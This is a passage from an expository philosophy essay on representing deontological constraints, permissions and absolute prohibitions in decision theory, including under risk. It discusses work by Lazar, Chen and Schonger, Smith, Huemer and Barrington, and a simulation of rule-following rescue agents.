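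The formula assumes that a/b stays the same from case to case. W. D. Ross thought that we must use judgement to weigh the duty not to harm against the duty to do good in each case, without a higher rule. McNaughton and Rawling defend a similar view in *Deontology*. If they are right, a ratio worked out from someone's verdict on one case may give the wrong answer in the next.

### Doing more than duty requires

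In Osherson and Weinstein's logic, an act is obligatory whenever doing it is even slightly better than not doing it. The usual rule of maximising expected utility is just as strict if we use it to define what is permissible, so supererogatory acts, such as giving away half your income, become required.

Suppose I have the last ticket for a play, to adapt an example of Lazar's. I would get 8 units of pleasure from it and you would get 10. If the numbers measure pleasure impartially, I must give you the ticket. Most people think I may keep it, so we might give my pleasure double weight. Keeping the ticket now scores 16 and giving it away scores 10, but this makes it *wrong* to give it away. Both options are permissible only if the weight on my pleasure is exactly 1.25, which makes the scores equal. Even then, if I enjoyed the play slightly more than expected, giving the ticket away would be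 wrong again.

We want to represent a permission to favour myself, and a permission isn't a weight. We could allow any weight between 1 and 2 on my own interests, and call an option permissible if it comes out best on at least one of those weights. That makes both keeping the ticket and giving it away permissible. But it also lets me steal the ticket from you when you would enjoy the play more, so we would still need a separate, larger coefficient for doing harm.

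Constraints and permissions to do less than the best therefore require different changes to the model. We can represent a constraint by giving some outcomes lower numbers, but to represent such a permission we have to change the rule that determines from those numbers which acts are permissible. A theory can also have one without the other. McNaughton and Rawling cite Samuel Scheffler, who thinks we may decline to maximise the good when maximising it would require too great a sacrifice from us. He rejects constraints, so on his theory it is never wrong to maximise the good.

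None of this is a problem if the numbers only describe what motivates someone. McNaughton and Rawling say that many deontologists see the duty to help others as limited, so people who reach a certain point, which is hard to locate, have done all that duty demands. We can give Clara a penalty for every pound by which her donations fall short of that point. Beyond it, her other concerns determine how much more she gives. If she is generous, she also has a bonus for every pound by which she exceeds her duty. But if we say that she may choose only the option with the highest total, the bonus becomes another demand.

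The difficulty also appears when we compare options two at a time. In Frances Kamm's example, which Lazar uses, you may go golfing rather than save a drowning child at high personal risk, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment, but you may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment. If permissible options are those with the highest utility, golf must be at least as good as the rescue, and the rescue at least as good as the appointment. Golf must then be at least as good as the appointment, which contradicts the last verdict.

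### Requiring and justifying

Lazar's solution is to distinguish two kinds of strength that a reason can have. Its requiring strength is its power to make it wrong not to do the act it favours. Its justifying strength is its power to make that act permissible. He supports the distinction with three cases involving runaway trolleys:

- A trolley is heading for ten people, and you can save them only by diverting it towards two others. You may divert it.
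- One trolley is heading for ten people and another for your son. You can stop either one harmlessly, but not both. You may save your son.
- A trolley is heading for your son, and you can save him only by diverting it towards two people. You may not divert it.

If a single number measured each consideration's importance, saving the ten would have to matter at least as much as not killing the two, and saving your son at least as much as saving the ten. Saving your son would then matter at least as much as not killing the two, so it would be permissible to divert the trolley in the third case.

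This argument assumes that each consideration contributes the same amount in every case. A function that scores whole outcomes could give all three verdicts, because no outcome occurs in more than one case. This reply is harder to give for Kamm's example, because the same three acts recur.

Lazar proposes a rule, which he calls RJ, that uses both kinds of strength. An act is permissible if there are no requiring reasons against it, or if all the reasons for it, requiring and justifying together, outweigh the requiring reasons against it. The following invented numbers show how this works:

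| | Requiring strength | Requiring plus justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Not killing two people | 60 | 60 |
| Saving ten strangers | 20 | 100 |
| Saving your son | 30 | 50 |

You may kill two to save ten, because 100 is more than 60. You may save either your son (50 is more than 20) or the ten (100 is more than 30). But you may not kill two to save your son, because 50 is less than 60. Under uncertainty, Lazar multiplies each strength by its probability in the ordinary way. If the diverted trolley had only a 50% chance of killing the two, the requiring reasons against diverting it would fall to 30, and you could divert it to save your son.

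Under a second, more specific rule, COST, an act is permissible if no alternative has higher expected utility, or if every such alternative either would require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it benefits her. I may keep the theatre ticket if missing the play is too much to ask for the sake of your slightly greater pleasure. If I would enjoy the play more than you, I may still give you the ticket, since keeping it would be better only because it benefits me.

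COST doesn't fit the trolley cases so easily. In the third case, losing your son has to be a reasonable sacrifice to avoid killing two people. But the first case implies that saving ten people is at least as important as not killing two. If only importance matters, losing your son should also be a reasonable sacrifice to save the ten, so you would have to let him die in the second case. To avoid this, Lazar would have to say that it is reasonable to demand more of people to avoid doing harm than to help. He would probably agree, but then the difference between doing and allowing harm has to affect both the utilities and what counts as an unreasonable cost.

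Both rules still use expected utility or something very like it. Lazar criticises Colyvan, Cox and Steele for adopting the maximising rule along with the numbers, because that rule leaves no room for supererogation. The drawback of his approach is that having two strengths for every consideration, or a separate standard of reasonable cost, makes it easier to fit whatever verdicts we started with.

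Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons*, draws a different distinction, between what you ought to do and what you are obligated to do. In his example, you ought to send your mother flowers for Mother's Day, but you must at least send a card. You ought to do whatever you have most reason to do. You are obligated to do it only if you would also be blameworthy for failing to without an excuse, which depends on whether someone could rightfully demand it of you. If flowers score 10, a card scores 6 and nothing scores 0, we can tell from the scores that you ought to send flowers. But we can't tell that your obligation ends at 6, because that depends on what your mother has a right to demand.

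Portmore also asks how moral reasons combine with non-moral ones. He describes a young person who could do the most good by becoming an investment banker, living on $35,000 a year and giving away the rest. Even if she has most moral reason to do this, she also has good reasons to raise a family, travel and do fulfilling work, so a life as a teacher might be the most choiceworthy overall. In the model U = S + k × M, teaching would then have a higher U than banking despite its lower M. Even if banking had the higher U, and she therefore ought to become a banker, teaching wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

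Portmore's distinction also suggests how to tell a penalty from a missed bonus when both would lead to the same choices. He says that guilt is fitting when someone fails to meet a moral obligation without an excuse. If Clara feels guilty about giving too little, she probably has a penalty for it, but if she only thinks it would have been nice to give more, she has probably missed a bonus.

### Testing for a term for the act itself

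Penalties for lying or killing apply to the act itself, whatever it leads to. In *Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022), the economists Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger devised a way to test whether people's actual motives include anything like this. They vary the probability p that a person's decision will be carried out. If it isn't, something fixed in advance happens instead.

Suppose first that she cares only about outcomes. If x is the outcome of carrying out her decision and x₀ is the fixed alternative, her expected utility is

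p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(x₀)

The second part is the same whatever she decides. In the first part, p multiplies the utility of every decision equally, so it can't change which is best, and her decision should be the same at any p above 0. Chen and Schonger prove this without assuming expected utility theory. Roughly, they assume only that she prefers a lottery when it shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Many theories of how people misjudge probabilities also satisfy this condition.

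Someone who always puts duty first, and uses consequences only to break ties, won't change her decision either. But now suppose that the decision d also has some value in itself, D(d), which she weighs against the consequences. Leaving out the constant part, she maximises

p × u(x) + D(d)

Suppose that giving half her money to charity would leave her 6 units worse off, even after counting her concern for the people it helps, but that deciding to give is worth 3 in itself. If p = 1, deciding to give has a total value of −6 + 3 = −3, so she keeps the money. If p = 0.25, the total is −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, so she decides to give. Lowering p reduces the expected loss from giving without changing the value of the decision itself.

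In a laboratory in Zurich, Chen and Schonger asked people aged 18 to 30 how much of 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) they would give to Doctors Without Borders. Each participant wrote down an amount and sealed it in an envelope. The experimenters then spun a wheel in public to determine whether they would open the envelope and carry out the decision or shred the envelope unread. The chance of opening was 15/16 for some participants and 3/16 for others. If the experimenters shredded the envelope, the charity got either nothing or the whole sum, depending on the group.

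Participants with the high chance gave 25% on average, and those with the low chance gave 38%. Most envelopes were shredded unopened, so the data cover only 71 of the 264 participants. The difference between the groups was significant only at the 10% level in a regression, but reached the 5% level in a comparison of medians.

A larger online experiment gave 902 people the chance to share 50 cents with the Red Cross, and the probability that their decision would count ranged from 1% to 100%. Average donations rose from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting. The overall effect of probability was significant at the 5% level. But the experimenters could see every decision, so some participants may have wanted to impress them.

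There are other possible explanations. A participant who wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average would give more at low probabilities if the charity otherwise got nothing, but less if it otherwise got everything. In the laboratory, donations rose at low probabilities in both groups. People may also not bother to think when their decision is unlikely to matter, and follow a generous rule of thumb instead, but laboratory participants spent about as long deciding at either probability. The pleasure of thinking of oneself as generous is harder to exclude. Chen and Schonger distinguish this from duty, but a participant remembers what she wrote even after the experimenters shred it, so either motive could produce the result.

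If there is a term like D, the moral weight we measure depends on the circumstances in which we measure it. When p falls from 15/16 to 3/16, the act's own value counts five times as much relative to its consequences. In a purely hypothetical survey, the act's own value may be all that counts. Chen and Schonger warn that experiments which carry out only a few of each participant's choices may make people look more generous than they are.

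They also estimated the share that participants felt a duty to give, assuming that utility falls as a gift moves away from that share in either direction. Their estimate was about 25%. On this assumption, giving 40% is as far from duty as giving 10%, so the model treats generosity beyond duty as a failure. They note that the model defines duty as giving exactly a certain share, not at least that share.

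The experiments, like the job applicant's choice, can't show whether D is a bonus for giving or a penalty for keeping the money. An experimenter could find out by letting people pay to take part or to stay away. Someone with only a penalty for giving too little might pay to avoid being asked for a donation, while someone with only a large enough bonus for giving might pay to be asked.

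## Absolute prohibitions and the problem of risk

A large enough gain can outweigh any of the penalties in the earlier examples. If a lie counts −30 for the job applicant, she tells it whenever it gains her more than 30. Some philosophers think that no gain can justify certain acts. Kant held that we must not lie even to protect someone from harm, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that we must never punish someone we know to be innocent. Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) groups these together as views that give one consideration lexical priority over another, so that no quantity of the second can outweigh the first.

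Absolute prohibitions are fairly easy to represent when the agent knows what each option will lead to, but their implications cause difficulty when an act only *might* break the rule.

### Four ways to encode the rule

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses choices like these three. In the first, you can spare a very large number of people a mild headache by killing one person. In the second, a doctor must give a dying patient one of two equally effective drugs, one with a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction and the other with a 1 in 10 million chance. In the third, you can relieve a friend's headache by driving to the pharmacy, with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone on the way. Many people would say that you mustn't kill the one person, that the doctor must choose the safer drug, and that you may drive.

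The table shows what four encodings of "never kill" imply, if we assume that staying at home carries no risk:

| Encoding | Killing to prevent headaches | Choice of drug | Driving to the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large finite penalty | Right if there are enough headaches | Safer drug | Right if the penalty is small enough |
| Infinite penalty | Wrong | Either drug | Wrong |
| Lexical priority | Wrong | Safer drug | Wrong |
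| Option filter | Wrong | Depends on how the filter treats risk | Depends on how the filter treats risk |

If the penalty for killing is finite, enough minor harms can outweigh it. Suppose a headache counts as −1. A 1 in 10 million risk of killing someone is then worth taking to relieve one headache only if the penalty for killing is below 10 million. But with a penalty that low, you should also kill someone to spare 10 million people a headache. A larger penalty forbids that killing, but it also forbids taking the small risk.

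A death can outweigh any number of headaches, without having infinite weight, if each additional headache counts for less. Suppose one headache counts −1 and each further headache counts half as much as the one before, so that two count −1.5 and three count −1.75. The total never reaches −2, so if a death counts −2, no number of headaches outweighs it. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have developed this idea for choices under risk. If a killing counts −10 million and all lesser goods together can never be worth more than 1,000, no gain can justify more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing, though large enough gains can justify smaller risks. This is ordinary expected utility theory, with no infinities. Its drawback is that the hundredth person's headache counts for almost nothing, although it hurts as much as the first.

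Mitchell Barrington's *Deontological Decision Theory* (2022) shows that this problem gets much worse when the goods with a ceiling are themselves important. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit, the first life you save is worth 1 million, and saving lives can never be worth more than 5 million in total. The president of a charity will save 5 million lives by going to work, and he can save one more by paying an extra dollar to travel in a different car. All the lives after the first are together worth at most 4 million units, so by this point another life is worth less than the dollar.

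*An infinite penalty* rules out killing for any number of headaches, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Both drugs therefore have an expected utility of minus infinity, and since neither is better than the other, the doctor may give either. Killing two people is also no worse than killing one. In real life even staying at home carries some risk of causing a death, so everything ties, including murder. (Extreme values swamp calculations about moral uncertainty in much the same way.)

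*Lexical priority* uses two numbers for each outcome, one for deaths and one for headaches. A death is worth (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). We compare the first numbers, and the second only if the first are equal, as we alphabetise words by their first letter and then their second. Expected utility also becomes a pair, with each number averaged separately. The drugs have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0) and (−0.0000001, 0), so the doctor must choose the safer one. Smith interprets this to mean that headaches don't matter morally until appropriate precautions against loss of life have been taken, not that a death is infinitely worse than a headache.

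But the drive to the pharmacy is also worth (−0.0000001, 0), which ranks below leaving your friend with a headache at (0, −1), because any difference in the first number determines the ranking. The doctor must refuse a drug that is riskier than another by one in a billion, even if it would also cure a billion headaches. Barrington quotes Shelly Kagan's remark that people who had to minimise risk in this way would "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". The lexical ordering violates continuity, one of the conditions for representing preferences by a single number.

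*An option filter* removes forbidden acts from the list before the agent compares utilities, so the agent never compares killing to prevent headaches with any other option. This comes closest to how absolutists tend to describe themselves, since they don't think of murder as an option with a very low score. However, the filter needs a definition of which acts to remove, and "acts that kill someone" leaves it unclear whether to remove acts that might kill someone but probably won't.

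### The skier

In Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can save them only by shooting him. We don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, the absolutist may allow us to shoot him in defence of the ten. If he isn't, he is innocent, and the absolutist forbids killing him however many people it would save.

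Huemer distinguishes three policies for cases like this. Zero tolerance forbids shooting if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. There is always some chance, so this policy forbids nearly all defensive force. A similar policy about promises would forbid almost everything, since any act might break a promise you have forgotten making. Maximal tolerance applies the prohibition only when the skier's innocence is certain. Hardly anything is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. The remaining policy is to set a threshold, such as allowing us to shoot only if the probability that he is innocent is below 5%.

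Now suppose there are two skiers on different mountains, each threatening a different group of ten, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible by itself, but the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or about 8%. If the threshold applies to the pair of shots, we may not shoot both skiers.

Huemer thinks that this conflicts with a very plausible principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is permissible to do A whether or not you do B, and permissible to do B whether or not you do A, then it is permissible to do both. He applies the same reasoning to Anscombe's rule about punishment. Suppose courts convict only when they are 99% sure of guilt, and 500 defendants are each convicted with exactly that certainty. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one defendant is innocent is over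 99%. Each conviction was permissible, but the system as a whole knowingly punishes the innocent.

The problem also affects views about what is valuable. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser benefits could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose, then, that you ought to support the arts instead of the poor whenever this has at least a 10% chance of producing a masterpiece. Two struggling artists need $10,000 each, and each has a 9% chance of producing one with your help. If you consider each $10,000 separately, you ought to give it to the poor. But if you consider the $20,000 as a whole, you ought to give it all to the artists, because supporting both has about a 17% chance of producing a masterpiece.

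An absolutist might try to avoid uncertainty by prohibiting only *intentional* harm to the innocent. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but he presumably knows whether he is trying to kill them. Huemer replies, following Jackson and Smith, that people can't be absolutely certain of their own intentions either, because some may be unconscious. We could restrict the rule to conscious intentions, but this wouldn't help with the skier, because we know that we intend to shoot him but not whether he is innocent.

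### Ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical priority can give satisfactory guidance under risk. He keeps the two-number utilities but, as Smith explains, ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold can vary with the stakes and the time the agent has to decide. If it is 1 in 5 million, the agent ignores the possibility of a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy. The drive is then worth (0, 0), which is better than (0, −1), so the agent may go. Killing someone for certain is still worth (−1, 0), and no number of headaches justifies it.

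Whether a risk falls below the threshold for being ignored depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are poisoned, while the rest would cure your friend's headache. The chance of handing him a poisoned one is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so we ignore all ten and give him a pill. If we also count each painkiller separately, every outcome falls below the threshold, and we have none left on which to base a decision.

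Lee-Stronach therefore proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most probable outcome of the same act. This guarantees that at least one outcome remains, but the verdict still depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we list each poisoned pill separately but group the painkillers together, each poisoned pill is about 10 million times less likely than getting a painkiller, so we ignore every poisoned pill. If we list all the pills separately, they are equally likely and we ignore none of them.

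Barrington argues that choosing one correct level of detail doesn't solve the problem either. He imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile with a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, one containing 99 civilians and the other 101. If the threshold is 0.3%, Boris is not permitted to fire. Doris faces two possible disasters with a probability of 0.2% each, so she can ignore both and fire. These are different situations, each described in a natural way, but the difference between them clearly doesn't matter morally.

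Barrington has further objections that don't depend on dividing outcomes. If you ignore the risk of a fatal crash, you have no reason to prefer a car that is a thousand times safer at no extra cost. You are also indifferent between a tiny risk of killing one person and an equal risk of killing everyone on Earth. And since you treat the crash as impossible, you should turn down a bet that costs a penny and pays a fortune if the crash happens.

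### Abnormal risks

Smith's own solution uses probabilities to calculate expected utility but a different measure, *normic* risk, to decide what to ignore. The more abnormal an outcome would be, meaning the more explanation it would call for, the lower its normic risk. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or a pedestrian running into the road. But if you pick a pill at random from a pile containing poisoned ones, picking a poisoned one needs no special explanation. You may therefore ignore the danger of the drive but not that of the pills, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

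Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal. "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so dividing an outcome into smaller ones can't make all of them abnormal enough to ignore. Every act has at least one outcome of degree 0, so some outcome always remains to calculate with. Smith proves that the verdicts eventually stop changing as we describe the outcomes more finely.

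This also bears on a common argument for continuity. Many people say they would refuse a gamble between winning $10 and losing their life, whatever the odds. Defenders of continuity point out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite a small chance of being run over. Smith replies that the two gambles differ because being run over would need an explanation, while losing a lottery wouldn't.

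The rule for "or" seems to help with Huemer's problem too. If a death on the first drive would be abnormal enough to ignore, and so would a death on the second, then so would a death on the first or the second, and we may make both drives. But the same reasoning applies to any number of drives. Suppose a company plans 10 million deliveries, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. The probability of at least one death is about 63%, yet by this rule the company may ignore it. Smith admits that his theory can allow us to ignore a highly probable outcome, and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and adds that his theory permits us to ignore such risks but never requires it.

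### Rounding the expected weight

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, leaves all the probabilities in place. He proposes his model for artificial agents that should refuse certain acts whatever the benefit, but it applies equally well to people. Each outcome has a *deontic weight*, which measures how well the agent does her duty in it, and a value, which measures how good the outcome is overall. She chooses in three steps:

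1. For each option, she multiplies the deontic weight of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.
2. She rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some number n, which depends on the context.
3. She takes the option with the highest rounded total, and breaks ties by expected value, without rounding.

Suppose each killing has a deontic weight of −100 and n is 10:

| Risk | Expected deontic weight | Rounded |
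|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million of killing one person | −0.00001 | 0 |
| 4% of killing one person | −4 | 0 |
| 6% of killing one person | −6 | −10 |
| 1 in 10 million of killing 8 billion people | −80,000 | −80,000 |

The drive to the pharmacy rounds to 0, so you may go if the benefit is worth the risk. A 6% risk of killing someone rounds to −10, so no number of headaches can justify it if a safe option is available. Unlike ignoring small probabilities, the model also gives different results for a small risk of killing one person and the same risk of killing everyone. Because killing is bad as well as wrong, the agent still prefers the safer of two cars when both round to 0.

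Rounding also stops tiny differences in risk from deciding most cases. If one drug has a 41% chance of killing the patient and another a chance one in a billion higher, both round to −40, and a billion cured headaches can decide the choice. Small differences still matter near a rounding boundary. A 44.9% risk rounds to −40 and a 45.1% risk to −50, so the agent must take the first regardless of any other benefits or harms. Barrington accepts this, because an absolutist for whom gains could always justify a little more risk would just be maximising expected value.

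The size of the steps leads to another odd result. If a risk-free option is available, benefits can justify at most a 5% risk of killing. But if the safest option already carries a 6% risk, benefits can justify a 14% risk, because both round to −10. The agent may therefore add more risk to spare people headaches when the situation is already dangerous than when it is safe.

Rounding alone doesn't answer Huemer either. An act that is certain to kill someone could be divided into 100 acts that each contribute a 1% risk, and each risk would round to 0. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk. In the case of the two skiers, after a first shot with a 4% chance of killing an innocent person, the second would no longer be permissible. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because it is no longer true that we may take each shot whether or not we take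 the other. But the second group of ten will die because we rescued an unrelated group first. The theory also has to specify how long a past risk counts, or a careful driver will eventually have taken so much risk that she may no longer drive.

### Ronnie's revolver

Barrington's agents can't be represented as maximising expected value because they violate the sure-thing principle. In his example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If it is Chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Suppose each death has a value of −1,000, the fright has a value of −1, and 200 people are at risk:

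| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | −1,000 | −1 | −10.99 |
| Don't pull | −200,000 | 0 | −2,000 |

Pulling the trigger has an expected deontic weight of −1, which rounds to 0. Expected value breaks the tie, so Ronnie ought to pull. But if he knew that Chamber 1 was loaded, pulling would certainly kill Amber, and preventing any number of other deaths could not justify it. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten her. So he ought not to pull if he knows whether Chamber 1 is loaded, whichever is true, but he ought to pull if he doesn't know. Someone who only maximised expected value would avoid this inconsistency, because she would also pull the trigger if she knew that Chamber 1 was loaded.

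Barrington argues that an absolutist should expect this result. Ronnie's duty would apply if he knew that Chamber 1 was loaded, and there would be nothing to gain if he knew that it wasn't. The risk is low enough to be permissible and the benefit still possible only while he is uncertain. In his earlier thesis, Barrington supports this with a variation in which the 200 people are in danger only if Chamber 67 is loaded. Pulling the trigger then has a 1% chance of killing Amber and a separate 1% chance of saving 200 people, which seems acceptable. The probabilities and stakes are the same as before, so it is hard to see why it should matter which chamber endangers the 200.

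The verdict that Ronnie ought to pull the trigger is still uncomfortable. Barrington himself says it is as though Ronnie knew God would advise him not to pull, whichever chamber was loaded, and yet he ought to pull. Ronnie also has reason to avoid information, and a duty he can escape that way seems a poor kind of absolute duty. If someone offers to open the revolver for free, he knows he won't pull the trigger after looking, whatever he sees, so looking has an expected value of −2,000. Refusing to look and then pulling has an expected value of −10.99.

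Philosophers often defend the sure-thing principle by showing that people who violate it can be led through a series of choices to an outcome that is worse by their own standards. Barrington replies that absolutists don't judge acts by outcomes alone, so they may accept a worse outcome to avoid violating a duty. This explains why Ronnie would let 200 people die if he knew that Chamber 1 was loaded. It is a less convincing defence of his refusal to look, since he refuses for the sake of better outcomes. Barrington thinks that, given plausible assumptions, absolutists have to give up either the sure-thing principle or transitivity, and that it is better to give up the sure-thing principle.

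### Filtering under risk

Barrington's 2022 thesis uses an option filter instead of rounding. The agent first removes every option whose expected *duty value* falls below a threshold, then maximises expected value among the rest. Suppose a killing has a duty value of −10 million and the threshold is −1,000. The agent may then take up to a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person, or a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing two. A car with a 1 in a million chance of killing someone has an expected duty value of −10, so the agent keeps it as an option. If a crash would also set off the world's nuclear weapons and kill 8 billion people, the car's expected duty value is −80 billion and the agent removes it.

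Unlike rounding, a filter can leave her with no options. If every option carries a 1% risk of killing someone, the filter removes them all, and Barrington leaves open what she should do then. The filter also violates the sure-thing principle, as the revolver case shows.

A second case worries him more. Suppose 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded and, if Chamber 1 is the empty one, many people will die unless you pull the trigger. Pulling it carries a 99% risk of killing Amber, so it is forbidden. But you could toss 14 coins and pull the trigger only if they all land heads. The risk of killing her is then 0.99 × 0.5¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,500, which passes the filter. If enough lives are at stake, you ought to do this. Barrington finds it hard to justify permitting an act because of a coin toss, but sees no way for an absolutist who accepts small risks to avoid doing so.

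The problem is slightly narrower than it looks. Once all the coins have landed heads, the chance that pulling the trigger will kill Amber is back to 99%, and the filter forbids pulling it. An agent who applies the filter at each step could therefore carry out the plan only by handing the gun to a machine before the toss.

### A simulation of agents with conflicting obligations

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared filters with pure utility maximisation in a simulated rescue mission. The software agents moved around a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims and five hazard zones. Each agent had orders to rescue one particular victim before a deadline, but might pass others on the way. Entering a hazard zone broke a rule. There were five types of agent:

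- The *amoral* agent pursued its assigned victim and ignored everything else.
- The *utilitarian* agent also turned aside for other victims whenever this increased a utility score.
- The *deontic* agent pursued only its assigned victim, but avoided hazard zones.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent avoided hazard zones and turned aside for others when this increased utility.
- The *dutiful* agent did the same, but only if it could still reach its assigned victim in time.

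Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each type on the same 1,000 random maps. In one version, entering a hazard square cost extra time as well as breaking the rule. The deontic agent then rescued its assigned victim in 81.3% of runs, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent, because the forbidden route was also slower. In the other version, hazard squares cost no extra time, which separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the delay:

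| Agent | Assigned victim rescued | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | Some |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% | Some |
| Deontic | 81.1% | None |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | None |
| Dutiful | 81.1% | None |

Obeying the rule therefore caused the deontic agent to lose about 19 assigned victims in every 100. The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 victims per run, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. The only substantial difference between the two is that the dutiful agent also filters out detours that would make it fail its assigned victim. A filter against entering hazard zones did not make the agent keep its commitment, so a separate filter was needed for that.

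The agents were built to avoid hazard zones, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the program worked. The experiment also doesn't show that filters do better than large penalties. The utilitarian agent's score gives hazard exposure a weight of 1, while picking up a victim is worth 50 and delivering one is worth 100. An agent with a penalty of 1,000 per hazard square might have behaved much like the ones with filters. Entering a hazard square always breaks the rule, so no agent had to decide whether to *risk* a violation, which is the kind of decision filters handle poorly.

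### Threshold deontology

The alternative is to accept that a large enough gain can justify breaking a prohibition. Threshold deontologists think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save two or ten others, but permissible if enough lives are at stake. Lewis held a view of this kind about duties in general. A utility function can represent such a view by giving killing a large but finite weight. If killing an innocent person counts −1,000 and allowing a death counts −1, the threshold is 1,000 lives.

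Expected utility theory then applies without modification. We should shoot the skier to save ten people if the probability that he is innocent is below 1%, because 1,000 times that probability is then less than 10. If he threatens 100 people, we may accept a risk of up to 10%. Two skiers pose no special problem. If each has a 0.8% chance of being innocent and threatens ten people, each shot has an expected disvalue of 8 and saves 10, and together they have an expected disvalue of 16 and save 20. Ronnie should pull the trigger even if he knows that Chamber 1 is loaded, provided that more than 1,000 lives then depend on his pulling it.

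If headaches have any weight and their weights simply add up, enough of them will still justify a killing. A threshold deontologist can exclude them and hold that only lives can outweigh a life. But this again gives lives lexical priority over headaches, so she needs to explain why she may drive to the pharmacy to treat a headache when driving carries a small risk of killing someone.

The usual objection to threshold deontology is that any threshold is arbitrary. It is hard to see why killing should become permissible at 1,000 lives and not at 900 or 1,100. The objection is most serious if the prohibition is absolute up to the threshold and then disappears. We would then have to let 999 people die, but with 1,001 in danger we would treat the victim's life as just one among many. A finite weight avoids this jump. At 1,001 lives, killing is better than refusing by only one life, so setting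 the threshold slightly too high or too low matters little by the utility function's own measure.

Absolutists who accept small risks cannot easily make this objection, because they have to choose a number too. Neither Lee-Stronach's cutoff of 1 in 5 million for ignoring risks nor Barrington's rounding to the nearest 10 follows from the idea of an absolute duty. The threshold deontologist can at least derive her number from other judgements. Alice's penalty of 200 for killing followed from her view that 10% was the highest risk of killing a bystander she could take to stop Bob. A critic can still ask why the limit is 10% and not 9%, and few people's judgements about risk are precise enough to answer that.

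## Separate moral features or one verdict on the whole

Anyone who sets a penalty of 1,000 for killing an innocent person assumes that such a killing counts the same in every act that includes it. If every moral feature works like this, the moral term M is a sum of fixed weights, positive for a kept promise and negative for a lie or an injury. M could instead be holistic, a single number for the act or the whole world, with no fixed contribution from any feature. If a kept promise counts 10 and a lie −15 on the additive model, then keeping a promise by telling a lie must count −5. On the holistic model, that act could have any value.

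The difference matters most in new cases. Someone who knows the weights of ten yes-or-no features can work out M for an act she has never considered. With a holistic term, she may have to judge each of the 1,024 combinations separately.

### The case for sums

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that personal and moral value are both additive. He starts from the things that matter for their own sake, such as freedom from pain or other people's well-being. A complete description specifies how things stand with each of them. He hypothesizes that the value of this description is the sum of the values of its components. This doesn't imply that twice as much money is worth twice as much, because a component's value can rise more and more slowly as its amount increases.

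There seem to be easy counterexamples. Schwarz likes riding his bike and likes listening to music, but not both at once. His explanation is that he can't focus on either when he does both, so focus must be another thing he cares about. A more serious example is the view, often attributed to Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives it numbers like these:

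| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row, so it has no fixed weight. But Graham Oddie noticed that we can describe the same four cases by whether the person is virtuous and whether she gets what she deserves. If virtue counts 4 and getting what one deserves counts 2, the sums are 6, 4, 0 and 2, as in the table. Schwarz concludes from cases like this that if the values don't add up, we have listed the wrong features.

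He thinks addition requires separability, which is a condition on preferences and involves no numbers. Roughly, if replacing one component with another improves the whole, it must do so whatever the other components are. The chapter *Separability* in Schwarz's textbook distinguishes a weak and a strong version. The flat-hunter's preferences are weakly separable if, for example, she always prefers the cheaper of two flats that are otherwise alike. She might still prefer a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, and the beach flat when both cost £400. Strong separability rules this out, because her ranking of any *combination* of attributes must not depend on the remaining ones.

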